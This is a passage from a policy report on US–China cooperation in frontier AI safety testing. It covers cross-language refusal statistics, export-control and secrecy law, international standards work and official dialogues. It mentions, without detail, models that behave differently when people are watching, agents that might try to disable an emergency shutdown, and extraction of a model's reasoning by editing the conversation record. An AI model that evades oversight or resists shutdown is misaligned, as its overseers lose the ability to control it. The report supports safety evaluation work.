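The procedure cannot detect when translation makes every question harder by the same amount, because the anchors shift too and the adjustment removes the whole effect. Testers then cannot tell whether the Chinese test is harder or the models are worse at Chinese. The procedure also needs results from many models, and Dhar and colleagues used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Five frontier models are far too few, so when a laboratory has run a private biology test on only that many, reviewers have to compare the answers to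 each pair of questions instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 harmful requests in English and the same 300 in Chinese. An automatic grader counts 270 refusals in English, or 90% (95% confidence interval 86.1% to 92.9%), and 246 in Chinese, or 82% (77.3% to 85.9%). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Because the requests come in pairs, the tester can examine the pairs whose results differ. The model refused 32 requests only in English and 8 only in Chinese. Bilingual reviewers then check all 300 pairs without seeing the automatic grades.

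Among the 32 requests refused only in English, they find nine mistranslations and five questions about laws that do not apply in China. They discard those 14 pairs and six other faulty pairs that the model refused in both languages. They also find that the grader missed six refusals in Chinese.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pairs | 300 | 280 |
| Refused in both languages | 238 | 238 |
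| Refused only in English | 32 | 12 |
| Refused only in Chinese | 8 | 8 |
| Answered in both | 22 | 22 |
| English refusal rate | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Chinese refusal rate | 82.0% | 87.9% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 8.0 (4.0 to 12.0) | 1.4 (−1.7 to 4.6) |

The interval for the difference uses only the pairs with different results. With *b* requests refused only in English, *c* refused only in Chinese and *n* pairs, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. After the review, it is √(20 − 16/280)/280, or about 1.6 points.

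Most of the apparent 8-point gap came from faults in the test. A real gap of up to 4.6 points is still plausible, so the result does not prove that the safeguards are equally strong. If the reviewers had found no faults, the original gap would have been good evidence of uneven safety training. The confidence interval before the review did not account for the faults, because it measures only the uncertainty from using a limited number of requests.

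### Which questions to share

| Choice | What it makes comparable | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Translated questions | One model's results in two languages, after a check of each question | Local expressions, laws and ways of disguising a request |
| Separately written questions | Different models in the same language | Whether a gap between languages comes from the model or from harder questions |
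| Common core with local additions | The core across languages; the additions within each language | A single overall score that means the same thing in both |

A common core of tests with local additions is the best shared baseline. The core could cover cyber offence and CBRN weapons, where Chinese and Western risk categories match closely. Cyber tasks are especially suitable because grading them doesn't require a model to interpret Chinese or English. Each side could then add harmful requests disguised in locally specific ways and report those results separately.

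Translation affects the ranking of models less than it affects individual questions. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the Global MMLU questions based on their difficulty in one language. The ranking of models on that half had a typical correlation of 0.877 with the full ranking in another language, and 0.949 for the mathematics problems. Two laboratories could therefore agree on which models are more capable before they have fixed every question, but they would need to take much more care with a threshold such as "80% correct".

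Because an attacker can choose which language to use, testers should compare such a threshold with the model's result in the most concerning language rather than its average across languages. For a capability assessment, that is the language in which the model performs best, and for a safeguard test, the one in which it refuses least. The most extreme of several scores is often partly due to chance, so testers should repeat the test in that language with new questions before acting on the result.

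## Clearing legal and political barriers to exchanging results

Two laboratories can usually compare their scores on a common core of tests without breaking any law. Neither the United States nor China has a statute that specifically prohibits exchanging AI test results. The legal limits depend on what the results contain, who receives them and whether they are already public, and they are stricter for material that would be more useful to an attacker. Much of what goes unshared could lawfully be sent, but is held back because lawyers advise caution, companies have their own bans and officials fear political trouble.

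| Material | American sender | Chinese sender | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Free once public; some unpublished cyber and biology methods need a licence | Free once public; the draft controls cover some cyber tools | Caution |
| Aggregate scores | Free unless classified | Free unless a state or work secret | Caution |
| Test questions | Free once public, but publication spoils them | Same, plus limits on "important data" | Caution; law for the most dangerous questions |
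| Detailed transcripts | Depends on content; nuclear weapons data is off limits | Depends on content; secrecy and vulnerability rules apply | Law, for the dangerous parts |
| Newly found vulnerabilities | Generally free to send to whoever will fix the flaw, unless on the Entity List | Abroad, only to the product's provider until the flaw is public | Law |
| Model access | Companies decide, unless the government intervenes | Online access is free; the weights of some unreleased models would need a licence | Company policy in the US, law in China |

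### American rules

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. Sending "technology" to China is an export, and explaining it to a visiting Chinese researcher can be one too. The regulations define technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, among other activities. Just reporting that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks probably doesn't fall under this definition, but sharing the scripts that got the model to write working attacks might.

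The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the online federal code (eCFR). Posting it on a public website is enough. A manuscript also counts as published when its author sends it to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, if the author intends to make it public. The exceptions for some encryption software and for files for making guns hardly matter here.

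A neighbouring provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of such research if the researchers intend to publish them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *fundamental research exclusion exemption* warns that researchers lose this protection if they accept limits on publication or on the nationality of team members.

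Testers planning an exchange want to keep private questions and dangerous transcripts confidential, but promising confidentiality can remove the exemption. Export law is therefore more lenient toward a result that a laboratory posts publicly, where attackers can also read it, than toward the same result sent in confidence to one Chinese laboratory.

An exchange can still be legal without the exemption. Americans can send a lot of ordinary unpublished technology to most Chinese recipients without a licence. They need one for sensitive categories, such as technology for producing certain pathogens, and for recipients on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy.

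Two of the Chinese organisations that a Western tester might most want to talk to are on the US Entity List. A Federal Register notice of January 2025 added Zhipu (now Z.ai) and nine related companies for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the grounds that it had developed large models and advanced chips for defence.

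Americans need a licence to send either of them any item "subject to" the export regulations, and the department presumes it will refuse. Published material is not subject to the regulations, so an American may send Z.ai a public paper and discuss it. Downloading Z.ai's weights is also lawful, because receiving something from a company on the Entity List is not an export to it. Sending an unpublished transcript that explains a new way of attacking software is much riskier.

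The committee that runs the list can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If the administration goes ahead, American testers will lose most of their ability to exchange information privately with DeepSeek on the day the listing takes effect.

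Secrecy law is stricter than export law. The export exemption for published work covers only unclassified material, and passing classified defence information to a foreign government is a federal crime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The government has long held that this includes information private people work out themselves. A laboratory that gets a model to produce a credible weapon design may therefore hold Restricted Data before any official has seen it. Passing it on can be a serious crime, so detailed results from tests of a model's nuclear weapons capability should be left out of any exchange with China.

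Whether cyber test results can be made public now depends partly on who ran the test. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified cyber benchmarking process under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted in building the process, so NIST's CAISI could not release those results on its own authority. Officials may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments.

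The order does not apply to other results. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but the order rules out mandatory licensing. CAISI published hacking scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the president signed the order, which is good evidence that officials do not regard every cyber result as secret.

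The best-known restriction on cooperation, the Wolf Amendment, stops NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance. It does not name NIST, so it does not stop CAISI from cooperating. Universities face pressure from the Pentagon, which keeps the 1286 list of foreign institutions it considers risky research partners. In August 2026, the Pentagon asked 30 universities for a full audit of their work with listed institutions, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). A university that depends on defence grants may turn down even a lawful joint study to avoid such an audit.

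### Chinese rules

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires the state to classify data by importance. Companies may have to pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and "core data" is protected even more strictly. Most companies with foreign partners used to worry about the "important data" category because its scope was unclear. In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration reduced this risk by issuing provisions on cross-border data flows. An organisation need not declare its data as important unless the authorities have notified it or publicly announced that the data is important. Data from academic cooperation can also leave China without an assessment if it contains no important data or personal information. Scores from capability tests, and probably most transcripts, meet this condition.

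Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. CAISI and UK AISI are neither, so the article does not stop a Chinese laboratory from sending them results. A cautious lawyer might still advise the laboratory to seek approval first.

The secrecy laws are harder to plan around because their limits are vague. The State Secrets Law covers secrets in science and technology. Since its 2024 revision, it has also covered "work secrets", meaning official matters that are not state secrets but whose release would do some harm. CAICT's unpublished rating of a named company's model could plausibly be one. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends espionage to the illegal supply of any documents or data "related to national security and interests" and does not define the phrase. The law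 does not prohibit sending a foreign government a test report, but a Chinese researcher cannot be sure in advance that a report on attacking power stations is safe to send, and the penalties are severe enough to make withholding it a reasonable choice.

China's 2021 regulations on software vulnerabilities contain a much clearer ban:

- Article 7 gives the provider of a network product two days to report a flaw in it to the industry ministry. The ministry passes the reports to the national cyber emergency team, among others.
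- Article 9 forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider.

Under Chinese rules, a Chinese tester whose model finds a flaw in the Linux kernel can report it to Linux's maintainers but not to CAISI. American export rules also make a product's maintainers the safest people to tell, because the controls on technology for hacking tools exclude "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it.

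### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the proposal to competition with Washington, while the ministry said it was routine and not aimed at any particular country.

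Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the ministry before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies to a foreign party. Sending a test score would not normally require registration, but licensing unpublished testing software to a Western laboratory might.

The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws, according to CCTV News's account of a ministry briefing. The ministry says it wants to keep such tools from terrorists and other malicious groups. But a good cyber test may use AI in both ways inside an isolated network, so officials could treat the test software itself as a controlled technology. The draft also adds technologies involving disease-causing microbes, and this could complicate joint laboratory work to check a biology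 test.

According to Rong (2026) in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, the restrictions would apply to any large model that used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, ranks among the ten most capable in the world, or was trained on important data. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

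The draft's exemptions soften these restrictions considerably. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it does not cover the published weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that developers who release open weights in future would receive automatic licences.

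For a foreign tester, how it gets access to a model matters more than the model's size. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API would not. A Western laboratory could therefore test ERNIE 5.0 online without anyone needing a licence, but Baidu would need one to give the laboratory the model's weights.

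The exemption does not cover testing an open-weight model before its release, because the weights are not yet public. The developer could offer online access instead, or try for an automatic licence, which would be available under the draft for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. The ministry expects such licences to take almost no time, although nobody has yet tested this with a safety evaluation.

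### Company bans and political disputes

American companies restrict Chinese access to their models more than American law does. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China and began blocking API access from there in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned from using its services, wherever they operate. Because these are company policies, either developer could make an exception for a laboratory such as CAICT. Concordia AI's public platform already includes scores for GPT and Claude models, so the bans have not kept every Chinese organisation from testing them.

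The US government can quickly turn a company's restriction into a legal one. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign persons from using two AI models, and by early July it had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, according to the Shenzhen centre's weekly bulletin. A joint test that depends on continued access to an American model could be lawful in May, unlawful in June and lawful again in July.

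Disputes over copying make companies less willing to allow exceptions. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts on Claude in October 2026 and stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which can be a way to extract the model's reasoning. Safety testing can look very similar to a developer, because testers also send thousands of automated requests, record the answers and would like to see the reasoning. A Chinese laboratory would need the developer's agreement in advance to avoid having its account blocked, and tests that rely on editing earlier messages may no longer work.

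In October 2026, the State Department also imposed new sanctions on five Chinese companies with ties to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). A judge had thrown out Ding's convictions for economic espionage and sentenced him to 12 months. Washington also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called that order an abuse of national security, but in the same statement urged the United States to make good use of the two governments' AI dialogue, Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing was evidently not ready to abandon the talks over the sanctions.

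In November, a new Commerce Department rule and tighter controls by American developers left Chinese laboratories facing a "dire future", according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. In their report of 20 November, the chairmen of the two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They recommended keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported.

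The chairmen's report has no legal force, and its recommendations concern using Chinese models rather than testing them. If anything, the chairmen gave testers more work by relying on NIST's assessment of a Z.ai model. But an official who proposes sending results to Beijing can now expect questions from Congress, and agencies often treat that kind of political risk as a prohibition.

### A worked example

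Suppose a small American non-profit with no government contracts downloads a Chinese open-weight model. In 12 of 60 runs on the non-profit's own equipment, the model finds an unknown flaw in a popular internet router and takes control of the router. The non-profit now has a score, a method for eliciting the ability, and a working attack on a flaw that nobody has fixed.

The tester should report the flaw to the router's manufacturer first. American export rules are favourable to this kind of report, although a manufacturer on the Entity List would be a problem. A Chinese manufacturer must inform the industry ministry within two days, so the tester should assume that the Chinese state will soon know about the flaw.

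| What the tester shares | With the public | With an unlisted developer | With Z.ai | With a Chinese regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and score | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful; certainly once public | Probably lawful; certainly once public |
| Elicitation method | Lawful | Usually lawful | Needs a licence unless public | Take legal advice unless public |
| Working attack | Generally lawful, but reckless before a repair | May need a licence | Needs a licence unless public | Probably needs a licence unless public |

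The tester may name the model and publish the score immediately. No general American law requires it to withhold the attack until the developer has fixed the flaw, but responsible researchers customarily do. This would be different if the tester had signed a nondisclosure agreement or used classified questions. If the model had instead produced a nuclear weapon design, the tester should publish nothing and call the Department of Energy.

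A developer that is not on the Entity List can receive the score and, in most cases, the method. It does not need the attack itself, because it can confirm the model's ability with its own tests. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure may not cover the attack anyway, since the model's developer is not responsible for repairing the router.

If the developer is Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), the tester can either apply for a licence that it will probably not get or publish the method before discussing it with the company. Publishing is simpler, but it reveals the method to attackers at the same time as the developer. The Commerce Department could solve this by issuing a narrow licence for warnings about dangerous abilities, and Washington would give up very little by doing so. After the department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a temporary licence that let Americans report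 security flaws to the company. The notice that listed Zhipu contains no similar provision.

The non-profit can email its public report to the Cyberspace Administration of China or CAICT. It should be much more careful with unpublished details, because the export exception for cybersecurity work largely excludes Chinese government bodies. If CAISI had made the discovery, its options would depend mainly on where the result came from. It could publish an ordinary benchmark score, as it did for GLM-5.2, and Chinese officials could read it the same day. Sharing a result from the classified process would require a decision by more senior officials, and at present the two governments would also need an agreed incident channel to deliver it.

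A Chinese laboratory could then repeat the test on the same weights and send back its own score, though it might well ask a ministry first. If the laboratory found a second flaw in the router during its runs, it could tell the manufacturer but would have to keep the details from the Americans until the flaw was public.

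## Writing test methods into international standards

A published standard lets Chinese and American testers use the same method without the legal problems of a private exchange. The main forum for writing one is SC 42, an AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Most of its documents deal with terminology, data, quality and management, and very few touch on severe risks.

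### From proposal to national standard

SC 42 can publish a full international standard or a technical specification (TS), which suits subjects that are still changing. A test method would probably begin as a TS and go through five steps:

1. Member countries vote on a proposal that sets out the document's scope and explains why existing standards do not cover it.
2. A working group of experts from those countries writes drafts.
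3. All the members study and comment on a committee draft.
4. The members vote on the final text. Each country has one vote, and a TS needs two-thirds of the votes cast by full members.
5. Each country decides whether to adopt the result as a national standard.

TS 25568, a project led by China, shows the early steps of the standards process. The proposal, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), names an Alibaba expert as project leader. Members had 12 weeks to vote on it, until 22 January 2025, and the work went to SC 42's group on trustworthiness. The committee draft went out for study on 8 May 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record (2026).

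TS 42119-2, a 34-page overview of how to test AI systems, has progressed further. Countries voted on the final draft from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO/IEC published it that November as *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025).

Countries differ most at the adoption step, where they can copy an international standard word for word, adopt it with listed changes, or write their own. The United States adopted ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks, word for word, as INCITS's *Information technology* (2023) records. China's counterpart, GB/T 46347-2025, follows that guide's description of the risk management process but adds its own model for grading risks. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the Chinese standard counts as neither an adoption nor a modified version.

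The same is happening with TS 25568, where Alibaba Cloud experts who contribute to the international text are also drafting a Chinese standard on the subject. They plan to keep the framework but rewrite so many technical details that the Chinese standard would not qualify as an adoption of the international one. Many of their Chinese colleagues wanted to publish the Chinese standard first. A Chinese vote for a test method in SC 42 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese laboratories will use it at home.

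### China's work in SC 42

China takes part through a national mirror committee, which follows SC 42's work and has its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute. SESEC counted over 100 Chinese experts registered with SC 42, which has more than 800 in all. They had led six published documents and were leading five more. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 40 published documents and 61 active projects, so Chinese experts led about 15% of the published documents and about 8% of the active projects.

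Most of the 11 Chinese-led documents concern data, computing hardware, training efficiency or ways of organising knowledge. The table shows the three that come closest to testing or safety, along with SC 42's main testing documents.

| Document | Subject | Stage | Led by China? | Bearing on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213 | How well a model sorts data into categories | Published 2022; broader revision under way | Yes | None |
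| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published 2024 | Yes | Some, on human control |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Committee draft, May 2026 | Yes | Names several, without tests |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 | No | General methods |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | In preparation from April 2025 | No | Could support safeguard tests |
| TS 42119-8 | Assessing generative AI that answers in text | Approved project with a draft | No | Treats safety as part of quality |

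TS 25568 is the most relevant of the Chinese-led projects. One objective in ISO's outline, which accompanied the proposal, is that the knowledge a model generates should pose no catastrophic threat. The outline mentions easier access to CBRN information and models that find and exploit software flaws. Another objective covers uncontrollable autonomy, including models that behave differently when people are watching.

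Western testers would recognise all of these risks, but the outline does not explain how to measure any of them. It also classes testing as a source of risk that is the same for generative AI as for older systems. That is hard to accept because models can recognise tests and their scores depend heavily on elicitation. The committee draft may be better, since experts had more than a year to work on it.

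The test methods are coming from elsewhere. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that Singapore had proposed TS 42119-8, the first international standard for testing generative AI. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, it will cover red teaming, interpreting results and good practice in documenting them. Those reporting rules would be useful in a shared baseline. However, the standard applies to systems that take text and return text, so a test of an agent that breaks into a network might fall outside it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) covers red teaming of any kind of AI, from choosing the risks to carrying out the attacks.

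An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, has checked how the company manages AI. Buyers can easily mistake the standard for a safety test, but the certificate is not evidence about whether the company's model can help somebody make a weapon.

Within China, the mirror committee concentrates on industry. The number of standards planned for China's national AI system grew from 280 to 344 in the second half of 2025. New priorities included grades of intelligence for televisions, glasses and loudspeakers, and protocols that let agents work together. In 2025 China also published a three-part standard for large models, whose second part covers test metrics and methods. Siemens was the only foreign company to help draft the first two parts.

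For 2026, the committee planned more benchmarks for large models and computing power, new groups for industries such as petrochemicals and cars, and a test bed for matching AI software to Chinese hardware. It also planned to lead international work on generative AI risks. Yang Lei, an official at the institute that runs the committee, said China used to borrow its testing methods from abroad but was moving to a "closed-loop" system in which it would supply its own. If that happens, Chinese and Western methods could diverge even if Chinese experts attend every SC 42 meeting.

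### TC260's working group on AI safety

The people who run China's frontier tests are better represented in WG9, the AI safety working group of TC260. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9, and CAICT is among the bodies that supply its vice-chairs. WG9 is a national group with no formal role in SC 42.

WG9 had 89 member organisations when it first met on 31 March 2026, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). Concordia AI joined soon afterwards. More than 200 organisations sent representatives to the second meeting in May to discuss 16 proposed national standards, Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported.

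TC260's published priorities for 2026 were:

- grading the risks of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- companion chatbots and other human-like services;
- the safety of agents;
- guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

None of the six is specifically about weapons or dangerous abilities. The first meeting's agenda, published by SESEC (2026), lists 11 separate titles, including the protection of minors, the detection of AI-generated content and the security of government chatbots. The titles on agents and code generation come closest to addressing severe risks.

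Two of the group's projects would be mandatory, which is unusual for Chinese AI standards. One covers companion services. The other covers agents, and was proposed by the Cyberspace Administration and is being drafted by China Mobile. It would require agents to have activity logs, an emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent" and that binding rules could hold back an immature technology.

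An emergency shutdown is a useful precaution against loss of control, but requiring one does not test whether an agent will try to disable it. TC260 may fill part of this gap. Its 90-page report on agents identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, including one on security testing and evaluation, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most of the threats were everyday ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

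Zhou's call to explore mutual recognition of evaluation results is more ambitious than anything on this list. In ordinary product testing, a country can accept a foreign laboratory's report if both sides use the same method and trust the body that accredits the laboratory. Frontier AI testing has neither a shared method nor an accreditation body that both sides trust. SC 42 is drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for assessing whether AI systems meet requirements, but Japan's AI Safety Institute pointed out in April 2026 that assessors still need specific methods and procedures. It also warned that conventional assessment may not keep up with systems that keep changing.

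The Japanese institute is aiming for assessments that countries can recognise mutually, so Zhou's proposal would interest at least one institute abroad. But Zhou proposed only exploring the idea, and TC260 did not make it a priority for 2026. A WG9 member and a foreign institute could start small by testing the same open-weight model under the same written protocol. They could then find out why their results differed before either government had to rely on the other's work.

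That spring, TC260 also set up a study group to track international cybersecurity standards and help China propose new ones. If WG9 produced a good test method, this group could help bring it to an international committee.

### The ITU alternative

Unlike SC 42, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so its members are governments, although companies and universities also take part. Its standards director, Seizo Onoe, wrote in a report on the ITU's (2025) AI summit that every step is decided by consensus. Under the ITU's more formal procedure, a study group first "determines" that a draft is mature, and the ITU then consults governments before approving it.

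Study Group 17 handles security at the ITU. According to its mid-2026 report, the group accepted 71 of 78 proposals for new work, or 91% (ITU, 2026). Starting a project there is evidently easy, but the acceptance rate does not show how many drafts will pass consultation or how widely they will be used. The drafts it determined that June included documents on email attacks and electric-vehicle charging.

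China is active in this study group. At a meeting with Japanese and Korean experts in Beijing in August 2025, Chinese delegates presented five of the 11 papers. China's communications standards association, CCSA (2026), reported that one described an AI safety governance framework and another gave China's view on restructuring Study Group 17. A CAICT researcher chaired the meeting. The study group scheduled its September 2026 meeting for Chongqing.

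The ITU has a technical report on evaluating AI security, with indicators for data, models and their environment, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. These indicators help establish whether an AI system is well protected, but they do not measure what the system could do to others. SC 42 is a better place for a capability test because it already has a testing group and several relevant drafts.

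### Does China use standards for its own advantage?

China openly treats standards as industrial policy. In 2024, the industry ministry, the cyberspace authorities and other bodies issued guidelines for AI standards, which CSET translated. The guidelines set a target of taking part in at least 20 international standards by 2026, which rewards quantity. The mirror committee wants closer ties with foreign standards bodies partly to create opportunities for Chinese products. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, a standards forum launched the drafting of global guidelines for AI-controlled industrial machines, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

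The United States has similar ambitions. A NIST presentation (2026) lists making the country "a pre-eminent force in the AI technical standards arena" among its aims. An American chairs SC 42, another manages it, and two British experts lead its testing group. China leads the group on computational methods. SESEC says China also leads the group on data, but SC 42's list from September 2025 names an American as that group's leader.

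The voting rules make it hard for any country to impose a text. China has one vote, and a technical specification needs 33 if all 49 full members vote, so 17 countries could block it. The United States also cannot stop a proposal by itself. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) sent a project on removing personal details from training data to a ballot despite an American objection.

Counting votes misses some of the influence on a standard, because the people who write the first draft decide what everyone else debates. The outline of TS 25568 proposes that generated content "align with mainstream social values". In China, a company could claim to meet that objective by passing the compulsory test for forbidden political content. Other countries could then find that an international standard makes censorship look respectable. Western delegates who want the phrase removed, or tied to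 something measurable, have to attend and comment on the drafts.

There is good evidence of China's commercial and political motives, but little that it controls SC 42. China's limited use of the committee to work on severe-risk testing is a bigger obstacle to a shared baseline than its influence there. American experts are also starting that work outside SC 42. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join a US project on the unique risks of frontier AI, including cyber and biological threats. If the United States and China each finish a national standard before comparing drafts, both will have to give up more to agree on a joint one.

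### Slow standards and short-lived tests

SC 42 members were discussing a proposal on AI testing in spring 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). AI Standards Hub's *Information technology* (2024) dates the formal proposal to 7 January 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The resulting overview, TS 42119-2, came out three years and ten months later. China's project on controllability took about three years to go from the decision to hold a ballot to publication.

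Schedules also slip. In *Opening Plenary Report*, Filip (2024) asked to extend two of the trustworthiness group's projects from 18-month and 24-month tracks to 36 months. The group that China leads put a "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more in its long-term plan.

Tests of frontier models do not stay useful for the 36 months that an international standards project can take. On one test that Concordia AI uses to measure how well models exploit software flaws, the best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. If a committee had started a 36-month project when the best score was 55.4 and set a threshold of 60, models would have passed it at least two years before the standard was published. By then, the published test questions would probably also have entered training data.

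A standard can avoid much of this problem by leaving out the questions and scores. The rules on what a test report must record will change slowly, as will those for checking translations, keeping questions private and retiring a test once most models pass it. Testing bodies could update the questions and thresholds separately, every few months if necessary.

An ISO maintenance agency might help by keeping frequently changing material up to date without a full revision, and ISO's proposal form includes a question about whether a standard needs one. The form also mentions publicly available specifications, a type of document that a committee can start without a formal ballot. National bodies can move faster still. Chinese agencies began warning about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in February 2026, and TC260 had drafted a guide to using it safely within a few months, AI Safety in China reported.

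Choosing the maintenance agency would be the hard part. An agency that held the private questions could leak them to its own country's developers, or it could set thresholds that favour those developers. China and the United States would probably not trust each other with either job. They could each keep a private set of questions that follows the same written rules, or give the work to a third country such as Singapore, which is already leading work on the standard for testing generative AI.

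## Using official talks and international forums

A standards committee can publish a test method, but only governments can send each other urgent warnings or agree to exchange unpublished official results. China and the United States held one official meeting on AI in 2024 and another in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They have not announced a common test, a shared threshold or an exchange of results. International bodies have done more on evaluation, but the one that runs joint tests was founded without China.

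| Channel | Who takes part | What it could carry on testing | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Diplomats, security officials and ministries | Views on risk | No announced testing outcome |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Trade negotiators, led by the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier | Vocabulary and methods, if testers attend | One meeting, with no published content |
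| Incident channel | Not announced | Urgent warnings | An agreement to set it up |
| AI safety summits | Ministers, companies and academics | Vocabulary and broad promises | Declarations and company commitments |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testers, without China at its founding | Methods and results | Three joint tests |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts, with an advisory panel nominated by governments | Vocabulary and published evidence | Definitions and reviews of research |
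| UN panel and global dialogue | Independent experts; all UN member states | Published evidence and general principles | A forum open to every government |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that choose to join | Possibly technical standards | Still a proposal in mid-2026 |

### Why the Geneva talks stalled

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists who attended. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese side came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist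 Party's foreign affairs office.

The two governments wanted different things from the meeting. China saw it as another way to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the same mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* and add that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

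Asia Society disagrees about the American team. It found technical expertise "sorely lacking" in Geneva and blames the channel's collapse mainly on its reliance on generalist diplomats and security staff. The two accounts may differ only in their definition of a technical expert, which could include people who have spent years on technology policy or only those who test models for a living. The White House statement does not name anyone from the American testing institute, although that institute belonged to the Commerce Department.

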